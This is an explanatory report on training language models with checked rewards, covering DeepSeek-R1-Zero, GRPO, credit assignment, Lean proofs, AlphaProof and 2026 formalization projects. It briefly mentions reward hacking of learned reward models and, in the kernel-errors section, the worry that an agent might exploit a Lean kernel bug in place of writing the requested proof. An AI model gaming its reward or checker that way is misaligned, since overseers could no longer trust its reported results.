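*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) applied this kind of reward to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had only learned to predict text. The researchers skipped the usual next step, training on worked examples, because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried. They named the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Like AlphaGo Zero, it learned without human demonstrations during this training, but its base model had already been trained on a large amount of human mathematics.

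R1-Zero's reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format. The format part required the model to write its reasoning in a marked section before the answer. Neither part depended on how the model reasoned. At each of 10,400 training steps, the model attempted 32 questions 16 times each, for about 5.3 million attempts in total. The questions covered mathematics, programming, science and logic.

The developers did not use neural reward models for these tasks, either for final answers or for individual steps. They had seen that such models are prone to reward hacking in long training runs, and retraining them would have taken more computing power and complicated the process. Karpathy had predicted this kind of reward hacking five months earlier in a thought experiment about Go.

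In the January version of the paper, the model's average accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. In the September *Nature* version, Guo and colleagues report 77.9%. The difference may be because they doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 steps, at which point accuracy jumped. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so Xiong and colleagues considered it too noisy for comparing training methods. But an increase from about 5 solved problems to about 23 is far too large to be noise.

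The attempts grew longer during training, from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The model increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches, and at one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often. In the algebra problem above, it interrupts its solution with "Wait, wait. Wait." and goes back to the original equation. Nobody had rewarded this behaviour directly, but it became more common because attempts that contained it tended to end in correct answers.

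R1-Zero was less useful for other tasks. Its solutions mixed English and Chinese and were hard to read, and it followed every instruction in only 46.6% of prompts on a standard test. For the finished product, DeepSeek-R1, the company added worked examples, a reward for staying in one language, and reward models for general helpfulness. R1 scored 83.3% on the same test and 79.8% on AIME 2024. The developers used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking. The answer checker had no such limit, and the developers used it to train R1-Zero for 10,400 steps.

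### What developers do differently now

*What Broke & Why* (November 2026), a practical guide, advises developers to make a task checkable "if you possibly can" and to use learned reward models when they can't. DeepSeek's basic choice has held up well, though much else has changed.

Before reinforcement learning, most developers now take a model trained on general text and put it through mid-training, a stage in which it learns to predict text that resembles the behaviour they want. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, a blog post from July 2026, explains that this raises the model's success rate enough for reinforcement learning to work.

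Developers have also corrected how the reward treats unfinished attempts. An attempt that reaches the maximum length before giving an answer normally counts as wrong, even if its reasoning was sound. When the DAPO team stopped training on such attempts, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 30% to 36%.

Training tasks have become longer and more varied. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), which covers a series of models released in October 2026, describes training in many environments where the model works as an agent, taking a long series of actions instead of writing one solution. Its developers use a growing amount of computing power to have AI agents grade groups of attempts, and they take special precautions against reward hacking. Contest problems with short answers are no longer a good measure of the best models. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports 97.0% on AIME 2025 for a medium-sized model.

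### How much information a reward carries

A pass-or-fail reward contains very little information. If p is the probability that an attempt succeeds, the average information in bits is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A checked answer gives at most one bit of information on average, as does the winner of a Go game. It reaches that maximum when the success rate is 50%. The average falls to about 0.81 bits at a success rate of 25%, as in the group with two correct attempts, and to only about 0.08 bits at 1%.

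In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, October 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares training on checked answers with ordinary training on text. A model that learns to predict text gets feedback on every token. Ord puts this at up to 16 bits per token at first and about 3 bits later, when the model can already predict most of what comes next. A reasoning model may have to generate more than 10,000 tokens to earn a single reward, so it gets less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. An agent that writes a million tokens for a task would get less than one bit per million. He concludes that training on checked answers provides between a thousand and a million times less information for the same computation.

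By this measure, R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or about two-thirds of a megabyte. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* tested whether storing so little information requires a large model. The researchers froze an 8-billion-parameter model and trained only an add-on with 3 million parameters, using about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. The rewards therefore contained at most 320,000 bits. Training the add-on worked as well as training the full model. This fits Ord's estimate, but it shows only that the necessary change was small, not that the model used every bit it received.

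Ord warns against reading too much into these figures, which are upper limits. A model may learn less from either kind of training. A reward for partial success could carry more than one bit, although he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. The bits also differ in value, because whether a solution worked is nearly always relevant to the task and the exact wording of a hasty internet comment rarely is. His best guess is that reinforcement learning produces great skill in the tasks used in training and little improvement elsewhere. He recalls a DeepMind program that was superhuman at Go but couldn't play tic-tac-toe against a child.

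The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a related argument in *bits per sample*. A model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts has to improve a thousandfold to reach a 1% success rate, and until then each attempt provides almost no information. Ordinary training on the correct answer is most informative in this range, because the model gives that answer a low probability. Reinforcement learning on pass-or-fail rewards therefore works best after other training has made success reasonably common.

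*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* accepts these figures but tries to explain why training can still improve a model noticeably within ten steps. It argues that all the bits from reinforcement learning concern the task, while most of what a model learns from predicting text does not. As evidence, it says that reinforcement learning works better than training a model to imitate its own successful solutions, even though imitation provides feedback on every token.

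That evidence is weaker than it looks. On average, a model would learn nothing from imitating an unselected sample of its own output. It learns from the selection, which the checker makes in both methods. The measured difference between the methods can also be small. When Xiong and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model only on its correct attempts, it reached 52.3%, and 56.1% once they added the clipping that GRPO uses. GRPO reached 56.3%, but it kept more variety in the attempts, which helped later in training.

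Go looks better by Ord's measure, but only partly because games are short. A game of 210 moves gives one result for 210 decisions, while a language model may make 10,000 or more decisions for each reward. But AlphaGo Zero evaluated up to 1,600 positions before every move, or up to 336,000 in such a game, so each result also took a lot of computation. The larger difference is that AlphaGo Zero's search also supplied detailed targets for every move, while GRPO has no similar targets for the tokens in the middle of a solution.

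### Which tokens get the credit

GRPO calculates a single advantage for each attempt and applies it to every token. If the model spends 3,000 tokens on a dead end before it finds the right approach, training makes the dead end more likely along with the rest of the attempt. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions deserve the reward. In Science News, Kambhampati calls it "strange" to reward only outcomes and then believe that the system has learned something about the process.

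Comparing many attempts solves part of the problem. In the group with two correct attempts and six wrong ones, each correct attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If one correct attempt and three wrong ones include the same pointless calculation, the pushes on that calculation add up to 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, which is zero apart from rounding. If both correct attempts test their solutions in the original equation and only one wrong attempt does, the pushes on this habit add up to 2 × 1.73 − 0.58 = 2.88, so training strengthens it. With only eight attempts, a useless habit will often appear in both correct solutions by chance, and such accidents average out only over many problems.

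The length of an attempt also affects training, because GRPO's original version averages over the tokens in each attempt. A token in a 10,000-token solution therefore counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token solution. According to *DAPO*, this means a model learns less from good long solutions and is penalized too little for rambling ones. *DAPO* gave all tokens the same weight, which raised accuracy only slightly but made training more stable.

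A value function offers a more direct solution. It lets AlphaGo Zero's search recognize a bad move as soon as the estimated chance of winning falls, without waiting for the end of the game. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard method before GRPO, applies the same idea to text. A second network, the value model, estimates the final reward after each token. If its estimate rises from 0.25 to 0.60 when the solution discards the false roots, that step is worth +0.35. PPO calculates the advantage of the token at position t by adding up such changes:

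$$A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}\lambda^{l}\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad \delta_t = r_t+V_{t+1}-V_t$$

V is the estimate before each token, and r is zero until the final reward. The setting λ determines the weight given to later changes. If λ is 1, the intermediate estimates cancel out, and the advantage is the final reward minus the estimate at position t. If λ is 0.95, a change 100 tokens later has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The credit for an early token then depends almost entirely on the value model's estimates over the next few dozen tokens, and hardly at all on whether the answer was right.

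The supplement to the DeepSeek paper compares PPO and GRPO on a set of mathematics problems. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with λ at 0.95, the default in most open-source versions. It did nearly as well as GRPO with λ at 1, the setting at which it relies least on the value model's estimates for intermediate steps.

DeepSeek's explanation for not using a value model is that the result of a long solution is very hard to predict from its first part. In Go, a stone stays on the board unless the opponent captures it, and the position shows nearly everything that matters for the rest of the game. A language model can write "wait" and abandon its last thousand words, so its early steps may be a poor guide to whether its final answer will be correct. The value model is also usually about as large as the policy, so it adds a lot of memory and computation. GRPO replaces it with the group's average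 reward, which is a rough estimate of the chance of success from the start of the problem, but not from any later point in the solution.

DeepSeek also tried to use a value model to guide a search through possible solutions, as AlphaGo did with moves. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which traces the project's abandoned ideas, reports that the value model was too hard to train, so search could not keep improving the policy. An early attempt to grade individual steps also failed, partly because it was unclear what should count as a step. Newer methods aim to assign credit to smaller parts of a solution without a value model. *IAPO* (2026), for example, measures how much each token contributes to reaching the correct answer and uses this to train models to write shorter solutions without losing accuracy.

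## Proof assistants as the closest counterpart to the rules of a game

DeepSeek left proofs out of R1-Zero's training because it had no reliable way to check them. A proof assistant is software that provides one, using a small trusted program to check every step of a formal proof. Like the scoring rule of Go, the check needs no reference answer, so it also works on theorems that nobody has proved. But someone first has to translate the problem into the proof assistant's language, and the translation may contain mistakes.

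### A small proof in Lean

Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, according to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026). It is a programming language in which people write definitions, statements and proofs as code. They usually build on Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics that Lean has already checked.

Consider the statement that whenever "P and Q" is true, "Q and P" is true as well. With ∀ for "for all", ∧ for "and" and → for "implies", it looks like this:

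$$\forall\, P\; Q,\quad P \land Q \;\to\; Q \land P$$

To prove a statement in a proof assistant, a user works on a proof state, which consists of hypotheses (facts available for use) and goals (claims still to prove). Commands called tactics change the state, as moves change the position on a Go board.

| Tactic | Hypothesis afterwards | Goals afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | none | the whole statement |
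| `intro P Q h` | h: P ∧ Q | Q ∧ P |
| `constructor` | h: P ∧ Q | Q and, separately, P |
| `exact h.right` | h: P ∧ Q | P |
| `exact h.left` | | none |

The first tactic takes any P and Q, assumes "P and Q" and names this assumption h. The second splits the goal into its two halves. The last two prove Q from the right half of h and P from the left half. Some moves are illegal. For example, typing `exact h` after the first tactic would cause an error in Lean, because h is "P and Q" and the goal is "Q and P".

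The statement is an example from *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), the *Nature* paper on DeepMind's system AlphaProof. The paper's proof uses only two tactics, because a general simplification tactic can finish the proof after the first step.

While the tactics run, Lean builds a proof term, a piece of code that contains the whole argument. Here it can be as short as `fun P Q ⟨hp, hq⟩ ↦ ⟨hq, hp⟩`, a function that takes a proof of P and a proof of Q and returns them in the opposite order. Lean treats the statement as a type, which specifies what counts as a proof of it. A small program called the kernel then accepts the function only if it has this type. Tactics can be long and complicated, but a mistake in one should not cause Lean to accept an invalid proof, because the kernel checks the term they produce.

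### AlphaProof as a one-player game

AlphaProof turns this procedure into a one-player game. The position is the proof state, and a move is a tactic. The system reads the state and writes the tactic as text. An attempt begins with a statement and ends when Lean confirms a complete proof or the computing budget runs out. Each tactic gives a reward of −1, and the return is the sum of these rewards. For a proof without splits, the return is minus the number of tactics, so shorter proofs have higher returns.

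Hubert and colleagues have AlphaProof count only the longest branch after a tactic splits a goal. Suppose the two parts take 3 and 5 tactics to prove. The return is −1 − 5 = −6, whereas adding up every tactic would give −1 − 3 − 5 = −9. If each part took 4 tactics, the sum would still be −9, but the return would be −5. The rule therefore favours splits into parts of similar difficulty. The kernel determines whether a proof is correct, but the preference for short and balanced proofs is the designers' choice, as a bonus for the margin of victory would be in Go.

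Like AlphaGo Zero, AlphaProof has a neural network with two outputs. One suggests tactics, and the other, a value function, estimates the return from the current state. AlphaGo Zero started from random moves, whereas AlphaProof's 3-billion-parameter network first learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, and then to imitate about 300,000 human tactics from Mathlib. A random string of characters is almost never a legal tactic, so an untrained network would hardly ever have found a proof to learn from.

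### Searching for a proof

AlphaProof adapts the tree search of AlphaZero. In each state s, a simulation picks the tactic a with the highest score. Apart from a setting that adjusts how strongly the search follows the network's preferences, the score is

$$Q(s,a) + c(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{N(s,a)+1},\qquad Q(s,a)=\gamma^{\,T-1}$$

T is the estimated number of tactics still needed, including this one, and γ is a constant below 1. If γ were 0.9, a tactic that completes the proof would have a Q of 1, and one that begins a six-tactic proof would have a Q of 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. As in Go, the second term, weighted by c, favours tactics to which the network gives a high probability (π) and which the search has rarely tried (N is the number of tries).

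A Go program can list every possible move, but Lean tactics are free text, so AlphaProof's network writes a few candidates. AlphaProof discards those that Lean rejects and merges those that lead to the same state. When the search keeps returning to a state, the network writes more candidates for it.

Goals that split into parts require another change, because a proof needs every part, while a player needs only one move that works. AlphaProof therefore works first on the part that looks hardest, by replacing Q with 1 − Q in the score. With γ at 0.9, this term is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 for a part that needs 3 tactics and about 0.34 for one that needs 5, so the search tends to start with the longer one. This makes sense because a proof of the easy part is useless if the hard part turns out to be false.

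AlphaProof also does not wait for an opponent to move. A Go program must eventually play a move it cannot take back, but AlphaProof keeps one search tree for the whole proof attempt and can return to any earlier state to try another tactic.

### Proof, disproof or timeout

During training, a scheduling program picks a statement and randomly assigns AlphaProof to either prove or disprove it. Disproving a statement means proving its negation, so the kernel can check both results the same way.

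An attempt can also run out of computing budget. This has no counterpart in Go, because it leaves the statement neither proved nor disproved. The statement may have a proof that AlphaProof didn't find, or it may be false. Some statements, such as the continuum hypothesis about the sizes of infinite sets, can't be proved or disproved from the usual axioms.

AlphaProof's network therefore trains only on the tactics in completed proofs and disproofs, along with some human proofs from Mathlib. The team discarded failed attempts. AlphaGo Zero learned from lost positions as well as won ones, but AlphaProof's value function learns only from states that led to a proof, so it never gets a label that marks a state as hopeless.

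Timeouts influence which statements AlphaProof attempts next. The scheduler gives a statement more computing time after each failure, up to a limit, but lowers its priority if the failures continue. It gives higher priority to new statements and to those that AlphaProof solves only some of the time. Prioritizing statements that are sometimes solved resembles the filter in GRPO that removes groups whose answers all receive the same reward.

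### A supply of starting positions

According to Hubert and colleagues, the main difference from board games is that proving has no universal starting position like the empty board from which all Go positions arise. No sequence of tactics leads from the statement about P and Q to an unrelated problem about prime numbers. To learn many kinds of mathematics, a system needs many statements to start from, and people had written far fewer of them in Lean than in ordinary language.

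DeepMind used autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematics into a proof assistant's language. Experts translated about 2,500 problems by hand, and the team trained a version of the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro on these translations to do the same. Where an expert translation existed, a low-compute version of AlphaProof tried to prove that the model's translation was equivalent to it, and the team trained the model further on the translations that AlphaProof proved equivalent. The model turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million formal statements, because the team asked for several translations of each problem and repeated the process as the model improved.

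Many of these statements must have been mistranslations. Shortly before the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the translator correctly translated 60% of 50 representative olympiad problems and 64% of 50 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, with a single final translation for each problem. It correctly translated only a third of the olympiad problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

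A mistranslated problem does less harm than a wrong reference answer, which makes the checker reward wrong mathematics. Suppose a problem concerns positive integers, but the translation also allows zero, which makes the claim false. AlphaProof can disprove the translated statement, and the kernel will correctly confirm the disproof. However, AlphaProof may learn little from some valid exercises. If a mistranslation contains contradictory conditions, any conclusion follows from them, and the proof may take one line. The scheduler limits the effort spent on such exercises by lowering the priority of statements that AlphaProof proves every time.

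An empty Go board takes no computation to produce, but AlphaProof's starting positions had to be translated, and this used more computation than any other part of the work. Translation took about 100,000 TPU days (a TPU day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day) over the whole project, compared with about 80,000 for the main reinforcement learning.

### Training on variants of one problem

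For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trains again on the target problem itself. Gemini writes variants of the target, such as special cases, generalizations, analogous problems and intermediate results that might help. A separate program systematically changes the target's conditions and goals. The most promising variants serve as models for more, over up to 15 rounds, until there are hundreds of thousands. A copy of AlphaProof then trains on both the variants and the target until it proves the target.

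AlphaProof can prove or disprove the variants like any other statement, so nobody has to check whether they are true. When AlphaProof can't solve a target, easy variants can give it its first successes, and training on these may help it solve slightly harder variants. Hubert and colleagues compare this to the mathematician George Pólya's advice to approach a hard problem through related, easier ones.

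### What AlphaProof achieved in 2024

DeepMind tested AlphaProof on three sets of problems in Lean. The miniF2F set comes from high-school competitions. The formal-imo set contains 258 past IMO problems, none of them in geometry. PutnamBench-test has 189 problems from the Putnam competition.

| Computation per problem | miniF2F-test | formal-imo | PutnamBench-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU minutes, search only | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
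| 12 TPU hours, search only | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU days, with variants | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU days, with variants | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Between the first and last rows, computation grows by a factor of 360,000, and the score on formal-imo rises by 25 percentage points. Even with the largest compute budget, AlphaProof proved only 20.3% of the combinatorics problems, compared with 75.7% of those in number theory and 72.6% of those in algebra.

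At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems that did not involve geometry, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. Each solution took two to three days of training on variants of the problem, far longer than contestants have. Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand, and they failed to translate one of the two combinatorics problems on their first day of trying. AlphaProof solved neither combinatorics problem. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system that solved the geometry problem, it scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal.

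Some of the problems required an answer as well as a proof, for example "find all functions such that...". Gemini proposed 500 answers to each of these problems, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each answer. This eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to Problem 1 and 98% of those to Problem 2, but only 7% of those to Problem 6.

### The large proofs of 2026

AlphaProof was a specialized system for competition problems. By 2026, general-purpose language models were writing Lean proofs of some of the largest theorems in mathematics.

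Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and mathematicians expected a Lean version to take years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of agents running on one of the company's internal research models finished a Lean proof in 11 days in August 2026. They wrote about 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib, and their proof uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

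In the first attempts, the agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating effectively. The successful run used a shared map that showed how the theorems depended on one another, so each agent could choose one that was ready to work on. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, humans commented occasionally on priorities but wrote no mathematics except the one-line statement of the goal. Agents usually checked one another's intermediate statements before anyone tried to prove them, and caught several false ones early.

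The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof runs to roughly 15,000 pages by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a complete Lean version in October, with 43.1 million lines that company staff and dozens of AI agents had produced in 24 days. Lean's kernel rejects arguments with gaps, so the translation exposed many small errors in papers that mathematicians had relied on for decades, along with 34 more noteworthy problems that the project had to resolve. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved by a different route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

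AI systems also use Lean to present new mathematics. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, reports that OpenAI put all its results on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, into Lean before announcing them in September. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### Errors in the kernel

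The kernel is a program, so it can contain errors. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that very few serious ones had been found over many years, until AI models became good at finding them in 2026. Some people began to worry that an agent might exploit such an error instead of writing the requested proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not yet seen an agent do this without instructions.

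Lean's developers responded by adding more kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) lists four besides the official one, and users can recheck a proof with all of them. One of the four, con-leche, comes with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction, as long as ordinary set theory is consistent. Anthropic's Claude wrote the kernel and this proof under Breitner's supervision. Mathematicians used con-leche in November to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

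An error outside the kernel has already affected a trained system. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports that older versions of Lean could report success for a tactic called `apply?` although the kernel had never properly checked the proof. At least three claimed solutions by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, DeepSeek's model for writing Lean proofs, depended on this error, which Lean's developers have since fixed. Rechecking finished proofs with separate software, as Anthropic did for Fermat's Last Theorem, makes such errors much less likely to go unnoticed.

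### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

A kernel without errors still certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement. It can't determine whether that statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives this version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

$$\forall\, a\; b\; c\; n : \mathbb{N},\quad n \ge 3 \;\to\; a^n + b^n \ne c^n$$

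Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers ℕ include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove this version, so the mistake would soon be noticed. A mistake that weakens a statement is more dangerous, because the statement can still be proved. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* describes how an AI system called Aristotle solved one of Paul Erdős's problems in a weaker form than Erdős had intended. People discovered the mistranslation only after the system found a trivial proof.

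For Fermat's Last Theorem, this risk is small. The statement fits on one line and uses only concepts that Mathlib already defines, and separate software confirmed that it matches Mathlib's own version. The agents' 29,500 intermediate theorems do not need the same scrutiny, because if one means something other than its textbook counterpart, it is still true and the final result still follows.

The classification of finite simple groups is harder to judge, because its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the 26 exceptional groups that fit into no infinite family. The Xena post reports meeting nobody who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully, and considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that they are right. The proof is some evidence, because if a definition described the wrong group, the correct one would probably be missing from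 the list and the theorem would be false. But a mistake that made the list too broad would not prevent a proof.

Readers also have to compare the formal theorem with the one in the accompanying paper. OpenAI released 290 results with Lean code in October 2026, and Xena counts about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. For one paper, on an algebra conjecture that had been open since 1960, the code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but readers can easily take "checked in Lean" to mean that the main theorem was checked.

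### The audit of Lean benchmarks

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* examines how common such errors are in five widely used sets of Lean problems. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman ran automatic checks on 13 published versions of these sets, about 10,300 problems in all. The checks produced 4,833 findings, and a program could prove the defect in 398 of them, for example by finding a counterexample or showing that a problem's conditions contradict each other.

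Neither number is an error rate, because most findings are warnings about possible mistakes and several versions contain the same problems. Half of the 398 proven defects come from one benchmark, ProverBench, and all 199 of these are claims that its files assert as axioms, which a prover could simply cite.

Many warnings concern Lean's arithmetic, which gives every operation a result. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and division by zero gives 0. The claim that (n − 1) + 1 = n is therefore false in Lean for the natural number n = 0, where the left side is 1. Some errors predate the translation. One ProverBench problem gives the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy by the formula x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x, but the original problem had swapped x and u. For example, x = 0 and y = 1 solve the equation, but they make the left side of the formula √3, which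 is not a power of 2 + √3.

These defects can raise or lower test scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues picked 20 problems with proven defects that made them impossible to prove, so two Lean provers solved none of them. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. In another benchmark, many errors had made the statements too weak, and correcting them lowered the provers' scores. A benchmark can contain both kinds of error, and readers can't detect either from its overall score.

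AlphaProof could learn from a false statement by disproving it. Benchmarks usually give credit only for proofs, so a false statement counts as a failure for every system.

### How accurate automatic translation is

In *StepFun-Formalizer*, Wu, Huang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model to translate problems into Lean and compared its output with human translations. The model's first attempt was equivalent to the human version for 40.5% of problems in the FormalMATH-Lite benchmark and 26.7% in ProverBench. *StepFun-Formalizer* reports these as the best results to date, ahead of general-purpose models such as Claude 4.

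In one example, a customer needs at least 550 donuts, which are sold by the dozen at $7.49 per dozen. She has to buy 46 dozen, for $344.54. An older translation model wrote a statement in which each donut costs $7.49. The cheapest order would then cost $4,134.48, and the claimed answer would be false. A person can easily see that the price is per dozen, but the model had to work that out, and checking Lean's grammar would not have caught the mistake.

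The scores of 40.5% and 26.7% probably understate the model's accuracy. A translation counted as correct only if one automatic tactic could prove it equivalent to the human version, so the test could reject a good translation that was phrased differently. Human experts accepted half of the model's translations in a small sample. Both benchmarks also appear in the audit, so some of the human translations are wrong. The strongest models of late 2026 are very likely better translators than this one, since they write definitions and statements for proofs with millions of lines. But those projects do not provide an accuracy figure, because a proof can succeed even if its intermediate statements differ from those in textbooks.

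Language models can help find mistranslations, but a person still has to check their warnings because many are false. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 look for six types of error in 92 problems, it found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct.

Translation errors limit how well Lean can check ordinary written answers. A checker can translate an answer into a formal statement and accept the answer if it finds a proof. Gupta and Joshi cite a system of this kind with a precision of 84.5%, so about 15 of every 100 answers it accepted were wrong.

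## Where new problems come from when there is no opponent

A Go program that trains against itself always has an opponent of about its own strength, but a fixed list of theorems doesn't get harder as a prover improves. *Designing Game of Theorems* (2019), an early proposal for self-play in theorem proving, illustrates the problem with an imagined contest. Two versions of a prover attempt the same 100 theorems from a library of formal proofs, plus Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The version that proves more of them wins. This contest can improve the prover until some version proves all 100. After that, small changes to the prover don't affect the result, because Goldbach's conjecture is still far too hard for it.

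Training on answers stalls in the same way, because problems that a model always or never solves give GRPO no training signal. To continue, a developer needs new problems of suitable difficulty and a reliable answer to each. A program can generate millions of questions in an hour, but they are of little use for training without correct answers. Developers have tried to get both from programs that generate problems with known answers, from models that write problems for other models, and from using the model's own most common answer as the label.

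### Programs that generate problems

In the puzzle Countdown, the player combines given numbers into an expression with a given value. A short program can pick 2, 3, 5 and 7, build (7 − 3) × 5 + 2 = 22, and show the player only the four numbers and the target. The puzzle must have a solution because the program built one first. To check an attempt, the program evaluates the expression and makes sure that each number appears exactly once, so it also accepts other solutions, such as 7 × 2 + 3 + 5.

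*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 100 such generators with matching checkers, covering algebra, geometry, graph theory, logic and common games. Each can produce a practically unlimited number of problems, with settings that control their complexity. If a model masters puzzles with four numbers, the trainer can switch to six. The leading models of 2025 still struggled with the hardest settings. *TRON* (2026) lists several similar collections, including SynLogic, Enigmata and RLVE, and adds 520 generators that produce pictures with questions about them.

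A program that generates problems needs no reward, because a person or a simple rule can raise the difficulty. Its labels are as reliable as its code. However, someone has to invent every type of problem and write a checker for it. A Countdown generator can make larger puzzles that require a longer search, but it cannot make geometry problems.

The checker does not always need a stored solution. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) gives integrals as an example. Finding a formula for an integral can be very hard, but a program can test a proposed formula by comparing numerical values at a few points. When problems are hard to solve but easy to check, a model can write the questions as well as answer them.

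### Models that set problems for a solver

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a single language model as both proposer and solver. As proposer, the model is given a few of its earlier tasks and writes a short Python program and an input that differ from them. Python runs the program and returns the output, which is correct by definition. For example, if the program finds the second-largest number in a list and the input is [4, 9, 2], the output is 4.

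The same model then acts as solver, with one of the three parts missing. It may have to predict the output 4, find an input that produces 4, or write a program that fits several examples of inputs and outputs. Python checks its answer. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer, and the proposer's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

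The proposer earns a reward of 0.875 if the solver succeeds in one attempt out of eight, but only 0.125 if it succeeds in seven. The reward therefore favours tasks that the solver can only just solve, whereas an even match in Go gives each side a 50% chance. Both roles lose points for badly formatted answers.

This training raised the average mathematics score of a general 7-billion-parameter model by 10.9 points and that of a code-specialized version by 15.2 points, although it included no mathematics problems. Models trained in the usual way on code gained an average of 0.65 points in mathematics. Across coding and mathematics together, the method outperformed earlier models trained on tens of thousands of human-written problems by 1.8 points. As with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the "zero" refers only to the reinforcement learning, since the starting models had already learned from human text and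 code.

Lean allows a much wider range of problems. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) describes an influential system that uses Lean, the Self-play Theorem Prover, in which one language model alternates between writing conjectures and proving them. Training encourages conjectures that are "barely provable" for the current prover. However, the conjectures tended to cluster in a few topics even when the starting theorems were varied, and training could become unstable because the problems kept changing.

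Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, study when such a loop can keep going. They treat theorems as points in a network, with links between related ones. If the network is well connected, a conjecturer that moves through it at random, in reversible steps, is enough to make the set of proved theorems grow exponentially. In practice, though, conjecturers drift towards artificially complicated theorems of little importance. For example, a conjecturer could hide an easy identity under ten layers of substitution. The prover would often fail, so the statement would look usefully difficult, but the prover would learn little mathematics from learning to prove it. Chen and Li propose choosing conjectures that keep the training set diverse.

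A Go opponent benefits from making a position confusing only if that helps it win, and winning is also what the other side needs to learn. A conjecturer rewarded for difficulty, however, can be rewarded for problems that are hard but irrelevant. The variants that AlphaProof trains on stay relevant because they all come from one target problem.

*CompassPlay* (2026) tries to build relevance into the reward. A second model proposes new conjectures based on theorems the solver has already proved. Its reward depends on how training on the new conjecture would change the solver's parameters, compared with how training on the known proof would change them. The reward is the cosine of the angle between these two changes, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. One variant also rewards novelty, since a near-copy of the original theorem would score well on the cosine alone.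 The experiment compares these rewards with a pure difficulty reward, a reward from an earlier system, SGS, and a conjecturer that does not learn at all. It counts how many of 3,323 target theorems the solver proves at least once. This measures progress on theorems that people chose, which success on generated conjectures cannot measure. Each method had only one run, so small differences would mean little.

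### The majority answer as a label

Python and Lean cannot directly check most word problems, because someone would first have to translate them. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train a model without any check. The model writes 64 solutions to a problem, and a program takes the most common final answer as the label. Training then uses 32 of the solutions and rewards those whose final answer matches the label. The researchers trained the model on the problems from each test, without using the answers.

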